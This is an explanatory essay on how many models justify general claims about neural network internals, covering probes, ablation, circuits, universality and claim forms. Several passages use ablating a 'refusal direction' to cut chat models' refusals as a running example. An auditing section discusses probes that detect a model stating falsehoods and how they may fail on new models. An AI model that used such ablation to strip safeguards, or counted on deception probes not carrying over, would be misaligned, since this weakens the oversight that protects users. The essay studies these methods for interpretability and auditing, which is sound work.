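# How many models justify a general claim about neural network internals

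## Findings inside neural networks and the general claims made from them

Mechanistic interpretability studies which parts of a neural network produce which parts of its behaviour, and by what steps. Researchers examine one or a few models, find a structure that accounts for some behaviour, and then often describe the result as a fact about "language models". This generalization is an inductive inference, like generalizing from a sample of patients to everyone who has the disease. The population of such a claim is all the models it covers, tested or not. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argued that the field has no clear principles for deciding when the inference is sound.

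### The parts of a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. The network processes an input through a series of layers, computing numbers called activations that vary with the input. Each layer transforms the activations from the one before. An internal finding is a claim about weights or activations, rather than outputs alone.

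Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the residual stream. Layers add to the stream and never overwrite it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the stream after a layer is

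stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output

where the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms each token's vector separately. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original input vector plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added, and researchers can split a computation into the contributions of individual parts. The attention output is itself a sum over several attention heads, small units that work in parallel and move information from some token positions to others.

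Before training, software sets the weights to random values determined by a number called the random seed. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. If a developer trains the same architecture on the same data with another seed, the result is a new model instance, called a refit.

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. Post-training then adjusts the weights to produce a chat model, which follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines some requests. Because the weights change, a finding about a base model may not hold for the chat model made from it. The training recipe is the data, objectives and settings used across all stages. Developers usually release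 several models under one name, such as Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2. Models that share a name and most of their architecture and training recipe form a model family. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can record and change the activations of these open-weight models. Outsiders can usually study only the outputs of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### Four methods and one example

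In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models tell a positive film review from a negative one. Their simplest prompts were template reviews that expressed an opinion with one adjective and one verb and left the conclusion for the model to complete. After "incredible" and "enjoyed", the expected completion is a word like "great", and after "horrible" and "hated", a word like "terrible". The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and had at most 2.8 billion weights. They are tiny and old by present standards, but the study used all four methods that most internal findings rest on.

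A **probe** is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To probe for sentiment, researchers record the model's activations for many reviews, label each review positive or negative, and fit a classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its coefficients define a direction in the model's activation space. The further a review's activations lie along this direction, the more positive the review. Tigges and colleagues compared the probe's direction with directions from four other methods, one of which subtracts the average activation for negative reviews from the average for positive ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's direction and the one found by subtraction had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that they point the same way. A random direction had a cosine similarity of 0.005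 with either.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. For example, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used texts labelled by emotion to extract directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, from two small Qwen2.5 models. A probe that received only a tweet's position along those eight directions sorted positive tweets from negative ones with 89 per cent accuracy in the smaller model and 91 per cent in the larger. They treated these figures as a measure of what can be recovered from the activations, and ran other experiments to find out what the models' own answers depend on.

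**Steering** is one such experiment. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running and observe the output. The activation vector h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. Tigges and colleagues started with an enthusiastic review and added the sentiment direction with increasingly negative strengths. The completions became steadily more negative about the film and stayed mostly coherent, so the direction can influence what the model writes. A strong push may also move the activations outside their normal range, a concern Tigges and colleagues raised about their own result.

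**Ablation** deletes a direction from a model's activations. For a direction v of length 1, researchers replace the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes only the component along v. If performance drops, the model was relying on something along that direction. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of the models' above-chance accuracy. Chance is 50 per cent with two labels, so a model that had scored 90 per cent would fall to about 60. Ablating the direction at commas alone accounted for nearly half of the loss, because the models had gathered the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation.

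Almost any damage to the activations lowers accuracy somewhat, so an ablation needs a specificity control, a comparison that shows whether the effect is specific to the direction in question. Khan and colleagues compared removing the space spanned by their emotion directions with removing random spaces, matched so that both removals changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing a random space in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in each model and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These small differences do not refute the 76 per cent figure, because the directions came from emotion labels rather than sentiment labels. But a reader could not have predicted either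 result from the claim that "language models represent sentiment as a direction" alone.

A **circuit** is a set of connected components that together perform a function. To find one, researchers often run the model on two prompts that differ only in sentiment, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the film-review task to nine attention heads. Some collect sentiment from the adjective and the verb and add it to the residual stream at a later occurrence of the word "movie". Others carry it from all three places to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

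That paper's title refers to large language models, but the direction appeared in two model families and the nine heads in a single model instance. The experiments do not show whether a model from another developer has the same direction, let alone nine heads with the same function.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that different networks learn the same things predates today's language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks with different random starts, which often end up equally accurate, learn largely the same features or "radically different" ones that happen to perform alike. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data from four random starts, and the accuracies fell between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. For each unit in one network, they then looked for the unit in another whose activity correlated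 with it most closely across thousands of images. In the first layer, the correlations for these pairs ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The networks shared a core of features, but some rarer features in one network had no counterpart in the other. Agreement was weakest in the fourth layer. Shared features should be easiest to find when architecture and data are identical, yet these networks matched only in part.

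In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a much wider claim, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They used "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that typically responds to some describable property of the input. Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. They had found curve detectors in four vision networks with different architectures. They called the claim speculative and the evidence anecdotal, and said that simple visual features might be the exception. They also noted that correlated activity does not show that two neurons detect the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be active on many of the same pictures.

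Olah and colleagues think the kind of research worth doing depends on how far the universality hypothesis holds. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers can compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise the entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, they must pick a handful of socially important models, study each one afresh and "hope they stop changing every year". It may also be partly true, so that some lessons carry over and others do not. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive even if universality failed. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that efforts to understand language models would then be practically doomed, because every network might solve the same task in its own way. That seems too strong, since a full account of one model that millions of people use would be worth having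 even if it applied to nothing else.

Later evidence suggests that universality is partial. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find good support for the weak form and less for the strong one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about general laws and cite many reports of similar representations across random initializations, sizes and architectures. But they acknowledge that the extent of this similarity is not fully known and depends heavily on how it is measured. Trott adds that two models may match in some respects, such as what a component does, but differ in others, such as where it is located. Believing in universality in general therefore does little to establish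 that a particular finding generalizes, so each finding needs its own evidence.

### Why the answer matters for safety

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor looking for safety problems in a network. Behavioural tests can miss rare but very harmful errors, and an auditor who can also examine the network's internals has a better chance of finding them. But the auditor's methods come from other people's studies of earlier models, and the model being audited is new.

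Suppose that researchers have found, in a few open-weight models, a direction that tracks whether the model is stating something it represents as false. An auditor builds the corresponding probe for a new model and runs it on a thousand conversations, and it never fires. This result is some evidence that the model was not making such statements if the finding is general, but no evidence if the direction was peculiar to the models in the original study. In the second case, an auditor who does not know that the finding fails to generalise will give an assurance without grounds. Barez and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about more ambitious work, arguing that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

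The evidence was narrow when Sharkey and colleagues reviewed it in January 2025. They observed that the vast majority of the research had dealt with three types of architecture: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT (a Google model from 2018 that processes a whole passage at once), and text models based on GPT, which predict the next token and come from many developers. They considered it still a somewhat open question how far the findings extend beyond these types. They added that studies confined to transformers generally do not separate what is peculiar to a model from what is not.

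### Is generality needed at all?

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that interpretability aims at general claims. Psychologists distinguish nomothetic research, which seeks laws that hold across cases, from idiographic research, which seeks to describe a single case well. Trott grants that generalisability would not matter if interpretability were idiographic. But he replies that the field does not appear to work that way, since it has long named universal circuits as a goal. He adds that universality would make interpretability far more tractable.

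The reply depends on what researchers want, so it does not apply to a team that wants only to describe one model. Such a team could report nine heads in GPT-2 small, but it could not draw a conclusion about language models, and an auditor of another model could not cite the result.

The other objection is that if software can soon find the features and circuits of any model with little effort, every model will be examined and nobody will need to infer what an unexamined one contains. The tools have advanced a good deal. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, software first breaks a model's activations down into features. A language model then reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a description of it. Another language model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and the description is scored on how accurate the prediction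 is. Newer systems do similar work for whole circuits.

Trott accepts that full automation might reduce the need to speculate about unobserved models, but argues that a theory of generalisability would still be valuable for two reasons. First, having a theory of what makes two models alike or different is itself a sign of scientific progress. Second, automated tools would produce many descriptions of individual models, and researchers could not make sense of these without a vocabulary for how the models are similar and different.

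Both reasons appeal more to scientists than to an auditor, who may be content with a correct description of one model. But it is hard for the auditor to know whether the description is correct. Barez and colleagues warn that a language model which writes explanations can repeat the same systematic error across every feature it analyses, and that automated reports can look rigorous while being incomplete. People trust such a tool because it did well on models where they could check its answers, so relying on it for the next model means generalising from those models. The tools also need access to weights and activations, which usually only the developer has if the model is closed.

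## Stating the claim: which models, which property, how many exceptions

The number of models a researcher must test depends on the claim. Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small judges film reviews to nine attention heads. This result shows that at least one language model works this way, but it is very weak evidence that most do. A single model that works differently would refute the claim that all do. A complete claim therefore specifies a population of models, a property, and the number of exceptions it allows.

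### Five forms of general claim

Let p be the prevalence of the property, that is, the share of models in the population that have it.

An **existence claim** states that at least one model has the property (p > 0). One carefully studied model with the property proves it. Refuting it requires examining every model in the population, so a failed search is only weak evidence against it. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, reads "large language models can" as this kind of claim, meaning that someone has found a way to prompt a model into the behaviour, and reads "cannot" as meaning that nobody has found one yet.

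A **majority claim** states that most models have the property (p > 1/2) or, more usefully, that exceptions make up no more than a stated share. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, give such a claim an exact form for models that people retrain from a published recipe:

Pr[S(h) < τ] ≤ ε

Here h is the model that a new training run produces, S(h) is its score on a test, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and ε is the largest acceptable share of failures. Choi and colleagues were concerned with performance, but S could also be the fall in refusals after an ablation. One exception is not enough to refute a majority claim, which would take a representative sample in which exceptions are clearly more common than ε.

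An average across models cannot replace a statement of how many are exceptions. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect made-up answers, changing only the random seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the cutoff, several of them near chance. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. An average ablation effect across several models could hide the same pattern.

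A **universal claim** states that every model in the population has the property (p = 1). One genuine exception refutes it, and proving it requires checking every model in the population. Universal claims are also risky because anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it, perhaps until the property disappears.

A **conditional claim** states that models meeting some condition have the property, for example that models trained to refuse harmful requests have a refusal direction. Only models that meet the condition can support or refute the claim. Other models are still worth testing, because if they also have the property, the condition is unnecessary. Researchers who add a condition after finding an exception need to test the revised claim on new models, since they based it on the old ones.

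A **trend claim** is a claim that the property becomes stronger, weaker, more common or rarer as models grow. Trott found such a trend in attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each size. In larger models, these heads tended to appear earlier in training and reach a higher peak of attention to the preceding token. A flat or reversed relationship would have refuted the trend, but one small model with a high peak would not. Because all the models came from one family and had the same training data, differences in training recipe could not explain the trend. Using one family also limited the range of sizes, so the result does not show whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

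### What a bare generic leaves open

Papers often don't state how many models a claim covers. "Language models represent sentiment as a direction" is a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many of its members it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "all" or "most" can answer the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot. Some generics also allow more exceptions than others. "Dogs are mammals" requires every dog to be a mammal, while "ticks carry Lyme disease" sounds true although most ticks don't carry it. Similarly, a few striking cases can make "language models deceive their users" sound true, and a reader may then take it to describe nearly all models.

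Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, measured how broadly people read such sentences. They showed 432 people 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine, some as bare generics ("statins reduce the risk…"), some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might". Respondents rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same questions, both rated the generics higher than laypeople did.

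These differences are modest, and the conclusions concerned people and medicines, so readers may treat claims about neural networks differently. But the results suggest that a generic claim written for specialists can become broader when other readers interpret it or an AI summarizes it. Peters and colleagues also found that participants rated the past tense as slightly more credible than the generic. "Ablating the direction reduced refusals in the six models we tested" is therefore an easy improvement on "refusal is a direction".

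### Nested populations

Trott's definition of a model instance offers a way to describe populations. Write an instance as m(A, θ, D), for its architecture, starting weights and training data. A wider population lets more of these vary. For a finding about a chat model, the usual candidates are:

- **Refits of the model.** A and D stay fixed and θ varies. In practice, a new seed usually changes the order of the training data too.
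- **The chat models of one family.** Size varies, and the training data may vary somewhat.
- **Current open-weight chat transformers.** Developers differ, and with them the data, the post-training and many details of the architecture.
- **All current language models.** This adds closed models, base models and architectures other than the transformer.
- **Current and future models.** This adds architectures and data that nobody has chosen yet.

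Extending a claim from one model to retrained versions of it is already a generalization. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished claims about an artifact, meaning one set of trained weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 versions of BERT that differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training data. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Some of this may come from small differences in training, since Sellam and colleagues could not obtain the exact original data. Either way, anyone who studied only the original BERT would have misjudged how models trained this way normally perform on those two tasks.

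Refits are scarce because they are expensive. *Pythia* (2023) trained one copy of each model and estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. The nine seeds that Trott used came out later, and only for small models. As a result, often nobody can sample the narrowest population on the list, because for most large models almost none of the networks in it have been trained.

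*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes models that differ only in their seed as "a small biased slice" of everything one architecture can yield, because other training settings matter too. The choice of population also determines what a study tries to explain. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers who compare seeds implicitly treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. That suits a claim about a training recipe, but not an auditor, who has to deal with the peculiarities of the one model a company has deployed.

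A claim about a wider population of "current models" needs a date and a list of the models it covers. Choi and colleagues, for example, surveyed the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in October 2026. They examined the documentation of the top 100 and of 200 drawn at random from the rest. Only three of these 300 models came with results from more than one training run, and none came with a figure for how often training fails. Readers can dispute whether downloads are the right criterion, but they know exactly which models the result describes.

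Nobody can list future models, so a claim about them has to rest on reasons to expect the property to last. Milička gives two contrasting examples. Current models have trouble counting letters because of how they split text into tokens, and this trouble may end when developers adopt another method. Habits that models pick up from stories in their training data are likely to persist, since developers have no reason to remove the stories.

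### Which property: association, intervention, counterfactual

Two claims about the same models can differ greatly in strength. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between establishing that activations contain some information, that later computation uses it, what role a component plays, and how the roles of different components depend on each other. An ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it does. Other components may partly compensate for the missing head, so the measured effect also depends on them. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. A claim about the algorithm could therefore have few exceptions even when a claim about particular heads has many.

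A claim about a single model can be unstable for the same reason. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 7,561 analyses of one model on one task, which differed only in choices an analyst could defend. About 48 per cent attributed the behaviour to early layers and 44 per cent to late layers. If a paper's claim omits the method of analysis, another team using a different method may appear to fail to replicate the finding, even in the same model.

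Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank properties by the kind of causal question they answer. They borrow a ladder with three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with refusal:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer helps to produce refusal |
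| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

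Evidence that models have a weaker property does not support a claim that they have a stronger one. Testing more models does not help, because it only widens the population the claim can cover. For example, even if probes could decode refusal from the activations of every chat model, this would not show that any of the models uses that information.

The counterfactual rung is in one respect easier to apply to networks than to patients. A doctor can never observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which comes close to settling what the activation did in that run. The rung is harder to apply to networks in another respect, because Joshi and colleagues also require an account of how the hidden variables behind the activations interact, and standard experiments do not supply it. This requirement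 matters most when a claim is about a concept such as honesty, because changing the activations may alter several concepts at once.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of papers goes beyond their evidence. They selected 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026 to span the main methods. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from these papers and assigned a rung to the method and a rung to the wording. The codebook placed "correlates with" on the association rung, "mediates" on the intervention rung, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung.

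Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63) used wording that a reader could place on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 41.1 per cent of claims, as when researchers intervene on some components and then say they have found "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4 per cent, as when researchers claim that a model "encodes" something because a probe succeeded. Such wording was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

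The exact percentage deserves little weight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, repeated the classification. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, against a threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34 per cent of claims, Mistral Large in 66 per cent, and Opus 4.5 in 42 per cent the second time. Joshi and colleagues give a much narrower range of 47 to 54 per cent, which allows only for a different treatment of some conventional phrases. They acknowledge that agreement between language models does not prove accuracy, because the models were trained on much of the same literature.

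The results depend heavily on what "encodes" means. The audit treated it as a counterfactual claim, but a checklist for researchers in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist's definition, a probing paper that uses the word has no gap. Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how a reader could interpret the wording, and that a gap does not make the underlying finding wrong. The audit also gives no figure for papers that make claims about more models than they tested.

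### Transportability

Any inference from tested models to untested ones applies a causal result to a new setting. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) formally analyses this problem, calling it transportability. A causal effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it for a target population using experiments in the original population and only observations in the target.

In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment x affects an outcome y in each age group z. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

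P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

where P refers to Los Angeles, P\* refers to New York, and do(x) means that an experimenter sets x. The formula weights the results for each age group in Los Angeles by the ages of New Yorkers. Suppose that 10 per cent of younger people and 30 per cent of older people recover when treated. If 30 per cent of people in Los Angeles are older, 16 per cent recover there. If half of New Yorkers are older, the prediction for New York is 20 per cent.

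Whether the reweighting is correct depends on causes that the data alone may not reveal. Suppose z were language proficiency, which affects neither treatment nor recovery but correlates with age. Then New Yorkers might differ in proficiency only because they learn languages earlier, and the reweighting would introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim make assumptions about these causes explicit in a selection diagram, a causal graph with a marker on each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Omitting a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a marker, the experiments reveal nothing about the target. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

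According to Joshi and colleagues, interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. They are easiest to apply when the model stays the same and the prompts change. Researchers could measure the effect of an ablation on each type of harmful request, then weight the results by how often users send each type. Moving to another model is much harder. Two separately trained networks can differ in every weight, so a selection diagram of individual weights would need markers everywhere. Researchers would have to find a coarser description under which the two networks share a mechanism, and give evidence that they do share it. The method also needs observations from the target, which researchers cannot collect for future models.

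### One refusal finding at five strengths

Researchers have tested whether ablating a direction makes chat models refuse less. Suppose, for illustration, that the property is that ablating one direction at least halves the share of harmful requests a model refuses, while ablating a random direction does not.

1. **"In this Qwen 2.5 chat model, ablating direction v halved refusals on our test prompts."** One model is all the evidence this needs. Another team could refute it by repeating the experiment on the same weights and finding no such effect.

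2. **"At least nine in ten refits of this model have such a direction."** This adds that the finding does not depend on a lucky random start. The wording also changes from "direction v" to "such a direction", because a refit need not use the same coordinates. Researchers must find the direction afresh in each network by the same procedure.

3. **"Every Qwen 2.5 chat model has such a direction."** This adds independence from size and allows no exceptions. If the claim covers only the developer's own releases, researchers could test all of them and have nothing left to infer.

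4. **"Most open-weight chat transformers available in December 2026 have such a direction."** This adds other developers, with their own data and post-training. It tolerates exceptions, but the tested models now have to stand for a much larger number of untested ones.

5. **"All chat models trained to refuse, now and in future, have such a direction."** This adds architectures and training methods that do not exist yet. No sample can include them, so the claim also needs an argument that training a model to refuse tends to create a single direction. A model that never learned to refuse would not count against it, but one that refuses without such a direction would.

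All five sentences make claims at the intervention level. Replacing "has such a direction" with "refuses by means of this direction alone" would make each claim stronger while covering the same population of models. Testing more models in the same way would not provide the evidence that the stronger claim needs.

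## Deciding when two models have the same mechanism

Claiming that most chat models have "such a direction" means counting each model with one as further confirmation, which is justified only if the models have the same thing. Tigges and colleagues found nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that classify film reviews. If a second team found eleven heads that do this in another model, whether that confirmed the original finding would depend on what the two sets of heads must have in common. They must share more than their answers, or any two models that did the task well would count as having the same mechanism, but they need not have identical weights, since even refits of one model don't.

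### Five axes of correspondence

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14m, a model with six layers of four heads each. The heads keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun, and they are heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. There is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 to do this job in a refit, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If the finding generalises, something else about the heads must carry over. Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models can correspond:

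- Functional: the circuits do the same job. For example, knocking out the noun phrase heads in either model makes it lose track of which adjective goes with which noun.
- Developmental: the circuits form at a similar point in training, for example after the model has processed about two billion tokens.
- Positional: the circuits are in similar places. This can mean the same layer, or the same relative depth, such as halfway through the model.
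- Relational: the circuits are connected to other components in similar ways. For example, the noun phrase heads in both models might take their input from simpler heads that attend to the previous token.
- Configurational: the circuits have a similar geometry. For example, the weights of all noun phrase heads might lie in one region of the space of possible weights.

Induction heads are the best-known candidates for a mechanism that many models share. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". According to Trott, earlier research has found heads with this function in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. Induction heads also have a relational structure by definition,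 since they depend on another head that attends to the previous token. Trott knew of no research on whether induction heads in different models share a configuration.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as the same. Agreement on other axes makes sameness more plausible, and disagreement is informative if researchers can connect it to some difference between the models. The refusal claims in the previous section use a functional criterion, the effect of an ablation on refusals. Researchers can apply it to open-weight chat models of any size, but two models could both meet it and still arrive at a refusal by different steps.

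### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested two of the axes, timing and position, in his study of heads that attend to the previous token. He examined each of the 36 Pythia models (nine seeds of four sizes) at 16 points in training. The models processed ten English stories of about a thousand words each. For every head and every sentence, he computed

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

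where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j while processing token i, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head with R = 0.8 gives, on average, 80 per cent of its attention to the token just before the current one.

In all four model sizes, the highest score began to climb after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. The shared onset is better evidence of consistent timing than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. All 36 models had the same training data, however, so the study cannot show whether the heads would form at the same point with different data.

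The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers. A paper that studied one seed and reported "a previous-token head in layer 3" would therefore have been wrong about some of the other seeds, while a claim about when such heads form would have held for all of them.

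The study's main limit is that Trott measured only where the heads attend. He did not ablate them or test what they contribute to the model's predictions. A previous-token head in the full sense must attend to the previous token, but that alone is not sufficient, because two heads with the same attention pattern could pass on different information. The results therefore concern the heads' timing and position, and do not establish whether they have the same function.

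### Weak and strong universality

Researchers find it hard to tell whether two language models use the same algorithm when nobody fully knows either algorithm. Some therefore study small networks trained on arithmetic, which they can analyze completely. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. In their main experiment, the elements are the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, and combining two means doing one after the other. The network receives elements a and b and must output their combination, ab.

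The algorithm they found relies on the fact that matrices can stand in for the elements. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network then proceeds in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

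Modular addition is a special case. It works like addition on a clock face, so on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the correct answer and the candidate c. The trace is largest when θ is zero.

A group can have several basic, or irreducible, representations, and networks can use different selections of them. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used two, which explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its output scores. Deleting everything else from the scores did not make its answers worse. They then trained networks with other seeds, architectures and groups. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but they differed in how many representations they learned, which ones, and in what order.

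Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality (models share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits) and against strong universality (all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits). They concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand the others. But mathematicians can list a group's irreducible representations in advance, so anyone who knows the algorithm can also list the circuits that a new network might contain, whereas nobody has such a list for language models.

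### The clock and the pizza

Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described what looked like a failure of even weak universality. They trained small transformers on modular addition and reported two different algorithms, depending on the attention layer. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle, so that a becomes the point at angle 2πfa/n, where n is the size of the clock and f is a frequency that sets how often the numbers wrap around the circle. They differ in how they combine the two points:

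clock: [cos(2πf(a + b)/n), sin(2πf(a + b)/n)]

pizza: [cos(2πfa/n) + cos(2πfb/n), sin(2πfa/n) + sin(2πfb/n)]

The clock algorithm adds the angles. For 2 and 4 on a twelve-hour dial (with f = 1), it gives the point at 6. The pizza algorithm adds the points as arrows from the centre, and for 2 and 4 the sum points to 3, halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum end up on one line through the centre, so later layers can work out the answer. The pizza needs only addition for this step, whereas the clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two points. Zhong and colleagues attributed the clock to transformers with ordinary trainable attention, and the pizza to transformers whose attention was fixed and uniform.

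Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, replied that both kinds of transformer learn the pizza. Instead of interpreting neurons one at a time, they grouped all first-layer neurons with the same frequency and studied the shape that their joint activity traces out over all pairs (a, b). Earlier work had found that the input to such a neuron is close to

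cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases that the neuron acquires in training. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron of the group, the activity forms a flat disc, which is the pizza. If the two phases vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock's circle cannot occur in either case.

They then downloaded one "clock" model and one "pizza" model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, a group's activity formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of its variance. They also trained hundreds of new networks and measured the distance between the distributions of their neurons' phases. The two types of transformer were 0.024 apart. A simpler network without attention, which adds the two embedded numbers directly, was 0.097 from one type and 0.124 from the other. Even the smallest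 difference was statistically significant, so the two types of transformer are very similar but not identical.

A fourth architecture, which places the two embedded numbers side by side instead of adding them, learned a torus, with four dimensions that each captured about a quarter of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same class of solution, because a linear map flattens the torus into the disc. They suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one universal shape or linear projections of it. This standard is looser than the one they applied to the clock and the pizza. A projection discards information, and the shape also affects the network's activity. In the disc networks, activity is strongest when a and b are close together, while in the torus networks it is about equally strong for all pairs.

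Whether these networks share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Do networks trained on modular addition agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, once they have learned the task |
| General method | Yes, they place numbers on circles and combine them |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Yes for three architectures; for the fourth, only if a linear projection counts as the same |
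| Frequencies used | No, they vary between seeds |
| Which neuron does what | No, the numbering is arbitrary |

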